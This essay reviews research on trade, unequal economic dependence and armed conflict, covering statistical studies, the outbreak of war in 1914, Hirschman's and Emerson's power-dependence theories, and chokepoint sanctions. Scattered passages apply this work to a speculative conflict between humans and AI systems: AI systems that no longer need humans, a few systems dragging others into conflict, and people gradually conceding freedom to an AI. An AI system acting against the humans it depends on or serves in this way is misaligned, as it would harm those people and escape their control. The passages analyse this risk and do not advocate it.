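Cheaper air freight helped some pairs of countries trade much more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, through the Suez Canal, while a plane flies less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes made little difference to them. Nobody chose these distances to promote peace, so if pairs like Lithuania and Iraq became more peaceful than pairs like Germany and Norway as air freight improved, the additional trade is a likely reason.

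This study produced the estimate that doubling trade lowers the risk of armed conflict by about 30 percent. In their CSIS article, Luck and Meissner add that trade made the remaining conflicts less intense and made governments less likely to see each other as rivals. The largest effects were in East and Southeast Asia. The researchers checked the result against a separate event, the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and the estimated effect on conflict was similar.

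This is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier studies provide, but planes also carry tourists, students, migrants and soldiers. If people who visit each other's countries become less hostile, as Montesquieu hoped, the estimated effect of trade will include some of that benefit. If better aircraft also made distant attacks easier, the estimate would be too low. The estimate also covers only trade that air freight created, presumably much of it in light and valuable goods, so it may not hold for grain or coal.

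The study's more important limit for the question of unequal need is that it measures how much two countries trade, not how much each needs that trade. One country's exports are the other's imports, so the amount is the same for both even if one could more easily do without it. If two pairs of countries each doubled their trade, one pair could become more equally dependent and the other less so, and an average over all pairs would not show the difference.

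Other recent work finds smaller effects. Ito compared each pair of countries with itself over time, while allowing for anything that affected either country in a given year. For two democracies, doubling their trade was associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a dispute, roughly a tenth of the 0.44 percent rate across all observations. Ito found no relationship between trade and disputes for two authoritarian governments.

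Morelli and Sonno describe earlier studies in which trade had a clearer benefit for peace between democracies or between highly developed countries. This fits the argument that trade restrains governments through the groups at home that profit from it. If that argument is right, the estimates from democracies are a poor guide to how trade would affect a party without such groups.

### What happens when either side has other partners

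Martin and colleagues asked why a large increase in world trade had not made the world much more peaceful. They argued, in line with the bargaining model, that trade with a rival lowers the risk of war while trade with other countries raises it. They tested this on data from 1950 to 2000, measuring trade four years before the outcome so that a dispute could not have affected the trade figures.

They found both effects, and they were largest for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. To measure them, they compared the average risk of a military conflict between such countries in 2000 with what it would have been if some kinds of trade had stayed at their 1970 level.

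| Trade assumed in the calculation | Chance of military conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 3.31% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.63% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 1.93% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 2.74% |

Trade between neighbouring countries made them less likely to fight each other, but the growth of their trade with other countries more than cancelled this out. Thirty years of globalization raised neighbours' risk of conflict by about a fifth, from 2.74 to 3.31 percent. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the changes were tiny.

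Later researchers have not always reproduced this result. Ito repeated the test for 1976 to 2014 and found that neither kind of trade had a significant effect when measured four years earlier, though both did when measured in the same year. Martin and colleagues had also tried to rule out reverse causation by using the tariff discounts that rich countries give to poor ones. Ito reran their code and found that a variable that should only be 0, 1 or 2 was sometimes 5 or 8. After Ito corrected it, the method no longer gave significant results. Schneider also reports a reexamination by Yakovlev and Spleen, in which the effect of trade with other countries depended heavily on how they set up the model.

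Morelli and Sonno found more support for a simpler version. They divided the two countries' imports from each other by their total imports, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Pairs with a higher ratio fought less, especially when they were close together. This ratio is closer to Barbieri's trade shares than to trade as a fraction of GDP, so her choice of measure cannot be the whole reason for her different result. The period she studied and the factors she controlled for probably matter as well.

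A recent case also fits the argument about other partners. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine shifted its trade away from Russia. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can Sanctions Deter Wars?*, estimate that this shift reduced the economic damage Ukraine would suffer in a war, and that having less to lose made a full-scale war more likely. Their estimates come from an economic model of one relationship, so they show how the mechanism could have worked there but are not further statistical confirmation of it.

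Finding new trade routes and partners may have become easier. *Come Sail Your Ships Around Me* (2026) finds that trade affected by one of the worst disruptions to sea transport in decades recovered within months because shipping companies adapted. If governments expect such recoveries, the threat of losing trade will worry them less.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to another trading partner is anything that could replace human work, such as a robot that maintains a power station. The evidence on direct trade suggests that growing trade between humans and AI systems would be reassuring. But if AI systems were also getting more and more of what they needed from machines, the results of Martin and colleagues suggest that the risk of conflict could grow even as trade grew. Those results are contested, but Oneal and Russett's weak-link score would also be near zero if trade with humans had become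 insignificant to the AI side.

### Unequal dependence and strategic goods

Peterson's *Dyadic Trade, Exit Costs, and Conflict* (2014) came closer than most studies to measuring vulnerability. It estimated how strongly countries' imports and exports responded to prices between 1984 and 2000. A country that buys almost as much of a good after its price rises probably has no close substitute and would be hurt by losing the supply. Peterson used these responses to calculate each country's exit costs, the losses it would suffer from ending the trade.

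Conflict was more likely when only one country had high exit costs and less likely when both did. The pattern was clearest for strategic commodities. This goes further than the weak-link assumption, under which a one-sided relationship gives no protection but does no harm.

It also seems to conflict with the bargaining model, in which one-sided dependence worsens the dependent side's terms but doesn't cause war. Both can be right if many of the conflicts in Peterson's data were threats that stopped short of war. For example, a strong country that moves troops to the border and wins a concession has still started a dispute that counts in the data. But Schneider points out that the stronger side has easier ways to get what it wants than military force, and that the weaker side may be more willing to fight but is less able to. Researchers have not settled which side starts these conflicts or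 why.

The kind of goods countries trade matters as well as the amount. The title of Zeng (2024), *Microchips and sneakers*, contrasts a product that has obvious military uses with one that has none. Zeng begins with the United States and China, whose trade grew more than a hundredfold between 1980 and 2010 while their relations got worse. Trade can also make a country stronger, and a country that expects to be strong enough to impose a better settlement may accept a few years of lost trade to get it.

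To test this, Zeng estimated how well each country could turn its gains from strategic trade into military power. Where the gap in power was not already extreme, more strategic trade could favour peace as long as the weaker country was relatively bad at turning those gains into power. The benefit faded as the weaker country got better at it. Chips, electricity and other things that humans supply to AI systems would be strategic goods in this sense if the systems could use them to become more powerful.

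### Capital markets

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, who model breaking economic ties as a way to show resolve, also tested whether investment matters more than trade. They pointed out that global capital markets are far larger than trade in goods and services. They found that countries linked by capital had fewer disputes, even after controlling for trade, democracy and similarity of interests.

The result fits the signalling argument, but the evidence is indirect. The regressions show that countries with capital ties fight less, but they don't measure whether governments read a market fall as a signal and change their offers in response. Investors also prefer stable places, so reverse causation is at least as serious a problem here as it is for trade.

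### Trade between communities

Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) compares South Asian towns to study trade and violence between communities rather than countries. In the Middle Ages, Muslims had an advantage in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus could not easily copy, so each community in the port towns provided something the other needed. Between 1850 and 1950, these old ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, although their populations were more mixed. Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the sea trade about two centuries before this period began.

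Jha attributes the difference to local institutions that grew up to support the trade and outlasted it. This is some of the most hopeful evidence that a period of mutual need can have lasting effects. But neither community later became self-sufficient, and the old ports' advantage weakened over time. Between 1950 and 1995, they were about half as prone to riots as other towns.

Jha and Moses Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, ran an experiment before the Israeli election of 2015. They gave randomly chosen Israelis shares or other financial assets to trade for up to seven weeks. Some received Israeli assets and others Palestinian ones. People who received assets were more likely than those who received nothing to vote for parties that supported the peace process, and were less opposed to concessions for peace.

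Because Jha and Shayo chose the participants at random, the assets must have caused the difference. The gains were too small and too indirect for anyone to vote a particular way to protect them. Instead, following the market seems to have made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects, so a stake in the economy generally was apparently enough, even without a stake in the other side's success. The study shows how ordinary voters can come to favour peace, but not whether their government then makes peace.

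### What no dataset contains

Trade dependence between some pairs of countries is already almost entirely one-sided. Trade with a small island state is a negligible part of the American economy, while the island may depend on it for much of its income. Studying such pairs might seem a simple way to learn what happens when one side does not need the other.

These statistical studies are a limited guide because they measure whether a dispute occurred, and a weak country that gives in before anyone makes a threat does not appear in the record as having lost anything. Oneal and Russett found that a fatal dispute was 71 percent less likely when one neighbour was about fifty times as powerful as the other than when the two were nearly equal. That could mean strong countries leave weak ones alone, or that weak countries concede whatever strong ones want. A count of disputes would be the same either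 way, though the difference matters a great deal to the weaker country.

The other problem is that the United States can do without the island but not without the rest of the world. Its treatment of small countries affects its allies, trading partners and voters, all of whom it has reason to care about. An AI system that needed no humans would have no comparable reason to treat them well, unless it cared about humans for their own sake or dealt with other AI systems that did.

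The records are also thinnest where evidence would be most useful. Russett and colleagues had to leave out many observations of North Korea, North Vietnam and Cuba for lack of adequate economic data. Oneal and Russett omitted all but the first year of each world war for a similar reason. The standard datasets cover only governments that their compilers recognise as states, so they leave out many of the peoples whom European empires conquered. These omissions include some of the clearest cases of a stronger party wanting land more than it wanted the people living there. Even those empires needed labour, food and soldiers from somebody, and every party that researchers have studied has depended on other human beings.

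## Why heavy trade did not prevent war in 1914

Statistical studies describe averages over many countries, but critics of the commercial peace often base their argument on the First World War. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and Russia mobilised its army in Serbia's support. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France two days later. Britain joined when German troops invaded Belgium. Most of these countries were among one another's largest export markets.

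### What Norman Angell argued

Norman Angell, a British journalist, was the best-known writer on trade and war at the time. In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1912) described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". People often say instead that he thought trade had made war impossible. For example, *Desperate Measures* (2020), an article about economic isolation in wartime, credits him with the view that integration had made war "unthinkable".

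The illusion in Angell's title was the belief that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power. Most Europeans assumed that a growing industrial country needed more territory and markets, and would take them from weaker countries if it could. Angell replied that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts, which lose their value when people stop trusting them. A German army that looted the Bank of England would ruin German merchants too, because their trade depended on English credit. A sensible conqueror would therefore leave property with its owners and so gain nothing. Germany annexed Alsace from France in 1871, but the Alsatians kept their property. Angell also noted that investors would pay 96 for a Belgian government bond paying 3 percent but only 82 for a German one, although Belgium had hardly any military power.

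Angell's argument differs from the usual one about lost trade. In the wheat and tractor example, he would have thought the valley worth nothing to its conqueror even if all the trade survived.

Governments that had not accepted this could still go to war. Angell hoped that a change in public opinion would remove the motive for aggression, but he did not ask countries to disarm in the meantime, and he titled one chapter "Armament, but not alone armament". *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) quotes a letter of March 1913 in which Angell called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". When the *New York Times* wrote in 1915 that events had refuted him, he replied that he had never written a book to prove war impossible. But Wyne also cites a report that Angell announced in 1914 that there would never be another war between European powers.

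The outbreak of war therefore doesn't refute Angell's book, but its argument has two other problems. First, it is less convincing about raw materials than about banks. Germany occupied the French iron-mining district of Longwy-Briey during the war and made good use of it, because an army can mine ore without the trust that banking depends on. Second, Angell wrote mainly about prosperity, and a government that fears for its country's survival may fight even if it expects to end up poorer.

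### Who depended on whom

In the years before the war, imports and exports together came to about 38 percent of national income in Germany, 52 percent in Britain and 54 percent in France, but only 16 percent in Austria-Hungary. Some economic ties were in strategic industries. Duncan Weldon reports in *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* (Engelsberg Ideas) that six German factories in Russia made 80 percent of Russia's chemicals, and that Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on coal from Silesia, in eastern Germany. Britain bought its synthetic dyes mainly from Germany.

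*Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) uses a standard historical dataset and provides the best evidence on particular pairs of countries. The table covers all ten pairs among the five main powers.

| Pair in 1913 | Trade, $ million | Share of first country's trade | Share of second country's trade | In the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 670 | 14% | 45% | Enemies |
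| Britain and Germany | 583 | 10% | 12% | Enemies |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 459 | 9% | 37% | Allies |
| Britain and France | 416 | 7% | 14% | Allies |
| France and Germany | 345 | 12% | 7% | Enemies |
| Britain and Russia | 276 | 5% | 19% | Allies |
| France and Russia | 117 | 4% | 8% | Allies |
| Britain and Austria-Hungary | 58 | 1% | 5% | Enemies |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 51 | 4% | 3% | Enemies |
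| France and Austria-Hungary | 32 | 1% | 3% | Enemies |

The countries in each of the two pairs that traded most went to war with each other. Their trade was also large relative to their economies. Germany's trade equaled 38 percent of its income, and 12 percent of that trade was with Britain, so trade with Britain equaled about 4.5 percent of German income. Trade with Germany equaled about 5 percent of British income. In Russett and colleagues' estimates, much smaller amounts of trade went with fewer disputes, so Britain and Germany should have been unusually unlikely to fight each other.

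Trade between Austria-Hungary and Russia, however, was worth less than 1 percent of Austria-Hungary's income. The dataset has no figure for Serbia in 1913, but its trade with Austria-Hungary had collapsed after 1906, when Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other customers, so by 1914 neither country had much trade to lose by fighting the other.

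### A war that began in the east

Gartzke and Lupu conclude that interdependence did not really fail in 1914. Between 1871 and 1914, Britain, France, Germany and Russia had several serious crises with one another and settled all of them without war. In 1898, British and French troops confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, until France withdrew. In 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese warships and fired on them. Britain was an ally of Japan but did not retaliate. Germany backed down over Morocco in 1906 and again in 1911. In southeastern Europe, where countries traded much less with one another, there were wars in 1876, 1877, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

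On this account, alliances spread an eastern war to the west. In 1909 Russia dropped its objections to Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia after Germany threatened war. In 1912 Germany refused to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and Russia told France that it would not fight even if Austria-Hungary attacked. Germany and Russia learned that the more determined side got its way, and that an ally might stop trusting them if they backed down again. By July 1914 each had decided to support its ally firmly, expecting the other to give way. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, thought that the more energetically Germany supported Austria-Hungary, the quieter Russia would stay.

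Gartzke and Lupu compare the 1914 crisis to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do it, they crash. In their view, Germany and Russia gave up control in a similar way by letting Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had much less trade to lose, decide how far to go.

Gartzke and Lupu's explanation accounts well for where the fighting started, but less well for why the heavily trading powers had kept the peace until then. They acknowledge that they cannot trace leaders' reasoning closely enough to show that concern for trade made those leaders back down. The western crises were mostly about distant colonies, which mattered less to the governments involved than Serbian nationalism did to a multinational empire like Austria-Hungary. France had a grievance closer to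 home, the territory it had lost to Germany in 1871, and never went to war over it, but Germany's army was a good reason not to, with or without trade.

Gartzke and Lupu also look at which countries joined the war later. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which traded heavily, stayed neutral, while Bulgaria, Romania and other less integrated countries joined. But a country's dependence on trade can restrain only that country. Belgium was as integrated as any of the neutral countries and wanted to stay neutral too, but Germany invaded it.

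This account has the most trouble explaining why Germany and Russia, the most important trading partners in Europe, both chose to risk war. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that trade may even have encouraged them, because each assumed that the other had too much to lose. This is an example of Morrow's objection to the opportunity-cost argument. It is also possible that German leaders wanted a major war and were not trapped into one by their ally. Historians have argued about this since the 1960s, when Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on Berlin. The political scientist Keir Lieber, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite, thinks German leaders did want a major war.

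Whoever is right about Germany, Europe's average level of dependence was a poor guide to the danger of war, because the countries that could start one and pull others in traded little with each other. An average for humans and AI could mislead in the same way if a few AI systems needed humans much less than the rest did and could draw others into a conflict.

### Trade as a strain on politics and armies

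The political scientist David Rowe thinks that trade did restrain governments before 1914, and that this made war more likely. He starts from the standard economic result that a country tends to export goods that rely on its abundant resources. Trade therefore raises the income of people who supply those resources and lowers the income of people who own scarce ones. In *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, Rowe argues that these shifts strain existing political alignments and make new coalitions possible. For example, when cheap grain arrived from overseas, European landowners lost income and pressed for tariffs.

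Rowe (2005), in *The Tragedy of Liberalism*, applied the same reasoning to armies. If a government has 100 million marks a year to pay soldiers, and each soldier costs 100 marks because he could earn that elsewhere, it can afford a million men. If trade pushes wages up to 125 marks, the same budget pays for only 800,000, unless the government raises taxes or forces men to serve for less. Rowe argued that the major powers therefore found it harder to maintain the forces they needed to deter an attack and relied more on allies, while the countries least constrained by trade became more threatening.

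This fits the importance of alliances in July 1914, and explains why restraining each government separately may not keep the peace. But the limit on armies cannot have been very tight, because Germany passed laws enlarging its army in 1912 and 1913, and France extended military service from two years to three. Rowe's argument also works only if larger armies would have deterred war, and the actual build-up seems to have frightened rivals at least as much as it deterred them.

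### Germany's fear of exclusion

Dale Copeland, another political scientist, emphasises what German leaders expected to happen to their trade. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, summarises Copeland's general theory this way: whether interdependence brings peace or war depends on what states expect of future trade. In Copeland's reading, German industry needed foreign ore, oil, food and customers, and Germany's leaders feared that other powers would shut Germany out. France favoured its own merchants in its colonies, and some British politicians wanted tariffs that would do the same for the British Empire. Russia was also growing stronger, so waiting seemed dangerous to German leaders.

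Some evidence supports this. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite, found that tariffs between Germany and Russia rose before the war. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, German leaders had also seen how much damage French and British investors could do by withdrawing their money.

However, the British party that wanted tariffs won none of the three elections between 1906 and 1910, and Britain stayed open to German goods until the war. Germany's industry and trade were still growing. German leaders could have feared for the future anyway, but Copeland's case depends heavily on how one reads the private statements of a few men. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Copeland's book, one reviewer agreed that economic worries matter in world politics but had doubts about the book's research design. The crisis was also about Serbia, so Copeland's account better explains why Germany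 was willing to risk war than why war broke out that summer.

In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, the historian William Mulligan (2026) connects Germany's economic weakness to the arms race in a different way. He argues that economic ties held the great powers back from war for decades but also gave governments new ways to put pressure on one another. Britain and France did this best because of their loans, banks and shipping. Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia did worse, and between 1911 and 1914 their leaders turned to military force to compensate. Weldon's review gives the examples of Germany, which enlarged its army after its defeat over Morocco, and France, whose governments steered loans toward building up the Russian and Serbian forces. None of these leaders wanted a general war, but their separate decisions made one much more likely.

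This account is attractive because it explains both the peace of 1911 and the war of 1914 by the same mechanism. Financial pressure made Germany back down in 1911, and Germany then prepared to resist it next time by other means. It is less clear that economic weakness determined who fought. Italy was one of the losers but stayed neutral until 1915, and Russia, another loser, had an army supported by French money.

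### What leaders expected the war to cost

A common explanation is that leaders expected a short war. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. If trade is worth 4.5 percent of national income a year, losing it for two months costs only about 0.75 percent of one year's income, provided that it resumes afterward. Even very large trade might therefore deter few leaders who expected a short war.

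Yet many officials foresaw something much worse. In late July, Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German army, warned the German chancellor that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades. According to *Germany in World War I*, a study of wartime trade policy, German officials assumed in their planning that Britain would cut them off from world trade for the whole war. France, Germany and Russia all expected to abandon the gold standard when fighting began, and held gold partly to calm the public, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The Conversation's *Four things we get wrong about World War I* argues that governments acted with a good deal of foresight and did not stumble into war through miscalculation.

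German leaders may have been more mistaken about who would fight than about how damaging a war would be. Gartzke and Lupu mention that Germany assumed Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect its commerce. The British government did not make its intentions clear until very late, and a firm warning in early July might have changed German leaders' calculations.

The costs also fell on people who had little say in the decision to go to war. Businessmen in most of the countries involved opposed the war, including bankers who stood to lose fortunes. The historian Richard Hamilton, whom Gartzke and Lupu quote, thinks there would have been no war if business had been in power. Monarchs, ministers and generals made the decisions, and they cared more about security and prestige. So groups that profited from trade favoured peace in 1914, as the theory predicts, but lacked the influence to secure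 it.

Losing trade may also have cost the powers less than people assume. In *Commerce and Conflict*, Gowa and Hicks (2015) assembled new data on wartime trade and found that countries replaced much of their trade with enemies by trading with others. The replacements were less efficient, but the cost of adjusting was small compared with the other costs of the war. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the powers were very sensitive to a break in trade but much less vulnerable to one. Gowa and Hicks conclude that trade deters war less when countries can reach other markets, and that 1914 is not the glaring exception that critics of the commercial peace claim.

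Glick and Taylor's *Collateral Damage* gives a gloomier estimate, with lasting losses that extend to neutral countries. The two findings are partly compatible, because a country can replace an enemy's goods quickly and still be poorer for years in a world that trades less. But deterrence depends on the losses that leaders expected in July 1914, which wartime trade figures can't show. Access to substitutes also differed between countries. Britain and France could buy from the United States by sea, while Britain's navy could block Germany's trade with most of its overseas suppliers.

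### British plans for economic warfare

Much of the world's trade relied on British banks, insurers, ships and telegraph cables, so Britain's power over German trade went well beyond its navy. In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the Admiralty planned to use all of this power to make the German economy collapse much faster than it would under an ordinary blockade. In Lambert's account, the government approved the approach in 1912, began to carry it out in August 1914, and gave up most of it within weeks.

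Britain had trouble turning the system against Germany because Britain was at its centre. The London Stock Exchange had already closed in a panic on July 31, and foreign merchants who could no longer pay owed London's financial firms large sums. Government departments responsible for trade and finance feared that harsh measures would ruin British businesses too. The United States objected to interference with its exports, and Britain could not risk alienating it. Officials had also expected neutral countries to take over trade that Britain gave up. Britain tightened the blockade gradually over the next few years.

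Other historians contest Lambert's account. Matthew Seligmann doubts that the government ever adopted economic warfare as its overall strategy. The dispute is mostly about how far ministers had committed themselves to this strategy before the war. Either way, Britain faced a dilemma, which Weldon describes as a choice between using its financial power against rivals and preserving the world economy that gave it that power. Britain's dependence on that economy did not keep it out of the war, but it limited how Britain fought at first.

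### What the war refutes

The war shows that the prospect of heavy losses does not guarantee peace. Some European leaders foresaw enormous losses, and their countries had far more trade at stake than most pairs of countries in modern datasets. They still went to war because they thought that backing down would be worse or that the other side would back down.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is only slight evidence that trade does not lower the risk of war. Suppose that the chance of a war among the great powers would have been 3 percent a year without heavy trade, and was 2 percent with it. The chance of at least one war in the 43 years from 1871 to 1914 would then have been about 58 percent instead of 73 percent, so a war would have been likely in either case. Someone who thought war practically impossible might have believed that trade had cut the risk to 0.01 percent a year. The chance of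 a war over the same period would then have been less than half a percent, so the events of 1914 are very strong evidence against that belief.

The long peace before the war is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the same example, the chance of getting through 43 years without a war is 42 percent with heavy trade and 27 percent without it, so the long peace only slightly favours the view that trade makes war less likely. Gartzke and Lupu's comparison of east and west adds some evidence, since it draws on many crises, but the two regions differed in much besides trade. Trade may have reduced the risk by a third or by much less, and we cannot tell which from this case.

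## How one-sided dependence gives power

In 1914 Britain could not use its hold over world finance against Germany without hurting British banks and merchants. A country that needs its partner much less than its partner needs it has no such problem, and may get its way without stopping any trade at all. Albert Hirschman explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, the book received one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review* at the time, and other economists rarely cited it. Its ideas have since returned under the name "geoeconomics".

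### The power to interrupt trade

Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade makes a country stronger. The supply effect is that imports provide things the country needs for war, such as oil and metals. The influence effect comes from every government's ability to stop trade at its own border. If Bulgaria would be much poorer without German customers, its government has a reason to keep the German government content, even if German diplomats never mention trade.

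In Hirschman's account, country A's influence over country B grows with B's gain from their trade, the length and pain of the adjustment B would face if the trade stopped, and the strength of the groups in B that live off it. One argument for the commercial peace is that exporters who would lose money in a quarrel press their government to avoid one. If only B has such exporters, their lobbying gives A influence over B.

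His main example was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany was short of foreign currency, so it made agreements under which no money crossed the border. When a Bulgarian merchant sold tobacco in Hamburg, the buyer paid marks into an account in Berlin, and Bulgaria could spend those marks only on German goods. A country with a large unspent balance in Berlin therefore had one more reason to stay on good terms with Germany. In 1938 Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for between 1 and 2 percent of Germany's trade in each direction.

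If trade between them had stopped, Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for more than half of its exports, while Germany would have had to replace a little tobacco. Hirschman reasoned that a country seeking influence would prefer small, poor partners, pay them more than anyone else would, and buy things that had few other buyers. Germany did pay above world prices for many of these imports, but Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary. Trade could also create power without anyone planning it as a weapon. He pointed out that the German policy had begun before Hitler took power, when Germany, a debtor with a weak currency, turned to countries in a similar position.

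To measure how concentrated a country's trade was, Hirschman squared each partner's percentage share, added the squares and took the square root:

index = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A country with two partners, at 60 and 40 percent, scores √(3,600 + 1,600), or about 72. Ten partners with 10 percent each give √1,000, or about 32, and a single partner gives 100. Squaring gives large partners most of the weight. Germany's share alone gave Bulgaria's exports a score of at least 59. An important limitation of the index is that it does not account for what the goods are. A country that buys 2 percent of its imports from a partner may depend on that partner completely if the 2 percent includes the only available supply of insulin.

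Historians dispute how much Germany got out of this trade. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined German foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. The adjusted figures show a regional pattern much like that of 1913. Exploitation was massive once it started, but it generally began with military occupation.

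This counts against the idea that Germany drained its small partners through trade. It is weaker evidence about whether Germany gained influence over them, since a buyer that pays generous prices may still be hard to refuse. The political record is mixed. Bulgaria and Romania joined Germany's alliance, but they also had territorial ambitions and feared the Soviet Union. Yugoslavia also sold a large share of its exports to Germany, but this did not secure its obedience. In March 1941, its officers overthrew their government two days after it joined the alliance, and Germany invaded the following month.

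### Emerson's rule, and four ways to change the balance

The sociologist Richard Emerson arrived at a similar idea by thinking about small groups of people. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, so that "X has power" means nothing until we know over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, whether or not A ever tries. His rule is that this power equals B's dependence on A:

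P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. One of Emerson's examples involves two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with the first but not the second. Emerson predicted that the first child, who now has an alternative, would slowly come to dominate the old friend, even if neither of them understood why. The second child has not changed, but she has less power because her friend needs her less.

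Two sides that need each other equally still have power over each other. Two people who depend on each other heavily can each demand far more than two casual acquaintances can. Emerson measured A's advantage by subtracting B's power over A from A's power over B. Two things determine each side's dependence, so there are only four ways to reduce the advantage.

| Change | Emerson's name for it | Example from trade |
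|---|---|---|
| B wants the good less | Withdrawal | B insulates its houses and burns less gas |
| B finds other sources | Extending the network | B builds a port for gas that arrives by ship |
| A comes to want more from B | Giving status | B offers A honours, or a product that A learns to rely on |
| A loses its other sources | Forming a coalition | B and A's other suppliers bargain as one |

Emerson noted that prestige is particularly useful to offer because recipients value it highly and givers lose little by granting it.

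He also described a response that does not change the balance, in which the weaker side alters its own values until the stronger side's demands no longer hurt. This removes the pain of one demand but leaves the weaker side no better defended against the next. A population that gradually stopped minding the loss of some freedom to an AI system would have made this kind of adjustment. It might report being quite satisfied while remaining as dependent as before.

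Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable because using power starts one of these processes. He left open which one, since that depends on the circumstances. For example, a country can burn less gas, but it can reduce its need for food only so far.

### Whether the weaker side has already paid

Keohane and Nye applied the argument to relations between states, and held that lasting power comes from the other side's vulnerability. In their account, how much of this power a government can use depends on how skilfully it bargains, how strongly each side cares about the issue and how much hardship each will accept. They also warned that economic pressure can provoke a military response, as when Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after the Americans had stopped selling it oil.

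In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, the political scientist Harrison Wagner (1988) used bargaining theory to argue that this reasoning is incomplete, because being less dependent does not by itself bring political influence. The dependent side may already have accepted a worse price because of its weakness.

Suppose A sells gas to B. A year's supply costs A 20 to produce and is worth 100 to B, so the trade creates a gain of 80, and the price determines how A and B split it.

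| Price | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 70 | 10 |

At a price of 30, B depends on the trade seven times as much as A does. Suppose two equally patient governments, bargaining only over money, would settle on 60. At a price of 30, A then has 30 of unused bargaining power. It can use this power to raise the price, or leave the price alone and ask for a political favour that costs B up to 30.

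If the price is already 60, A has no unused bargaining power. It could threaten to stop the gas unless B also votes its way at the United Nations, but A would lose 40 by carrying out the threat, and B can refuse to give more than the bargained price. A can still buy the vote by lowering the price. If the vote is worth 15 to A and B would lose only 5 by casting it, A can lower the price to 50, and each side ends up with 45 instead of 40. If B would lose 25, no price cut can make both sides better off, so A does not get the vote.

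The purchase works the same way whichever side needs the trade more. B could also buy a favour from A by paying more for gas. Wagner therefore concluded that neither the degree nor the direction of asymmetry affects whether money is exchanged for political concessions. He added that a large country that sets the most profitable tariff gives up any chance of using its trade for political influence, because it has already taken as money what it could have taken as political concessions.

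The objection is correct but incomplete, and it explains why one-sided trade so often has no visible political effect. How strong it is depends on how the two sides set their prices. In most trade, private firms compete, and no government collects the difference between what buyers pay and what they would pay if they had to. The gap between the price and the buyer's loss from a cutoff can be very large, and any government that decides to use it can do so. In the earlier example of a one-sided bargain, B kept all 20 of the gains from trade, so A could take up to 20 more of whatever was in dispute. Wagner also recognised that governments may value a good differently from markets. When the supply of oil stops and governments must ration it, the foreign seller may have more bargaining power than its market position suggests.

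The dependent side is also no better off under this argument. B loses its gains from trade whether it gives up money or makes political concessions, and the choice mostly matters for what happens afterwards. B can renegotiate a bad price next year, but giving up a military base, or the right to inspect what its partner is doing, may weaken B in every later negotiation.

### Control of chokepoints

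Hirschman, Emerson and Wagner mostly analysed two parties at a time. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks instead. Banks join the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes it even more useful to the next bank. As this repeats, a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can then put pressure on countries it hardly trades with.

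Iran is the clearest example. The United States banned almost all trade with Iran in 1995, so by Hirschman's measure it had very little left to withhold. But Iran sold its oil to other countries, and the buyers paid through international banks that relied on access to dollars, which the United States controls, and on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. The disconnection, a European embargo and American threats against other buyers together roughly halved Iran's oil exports. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

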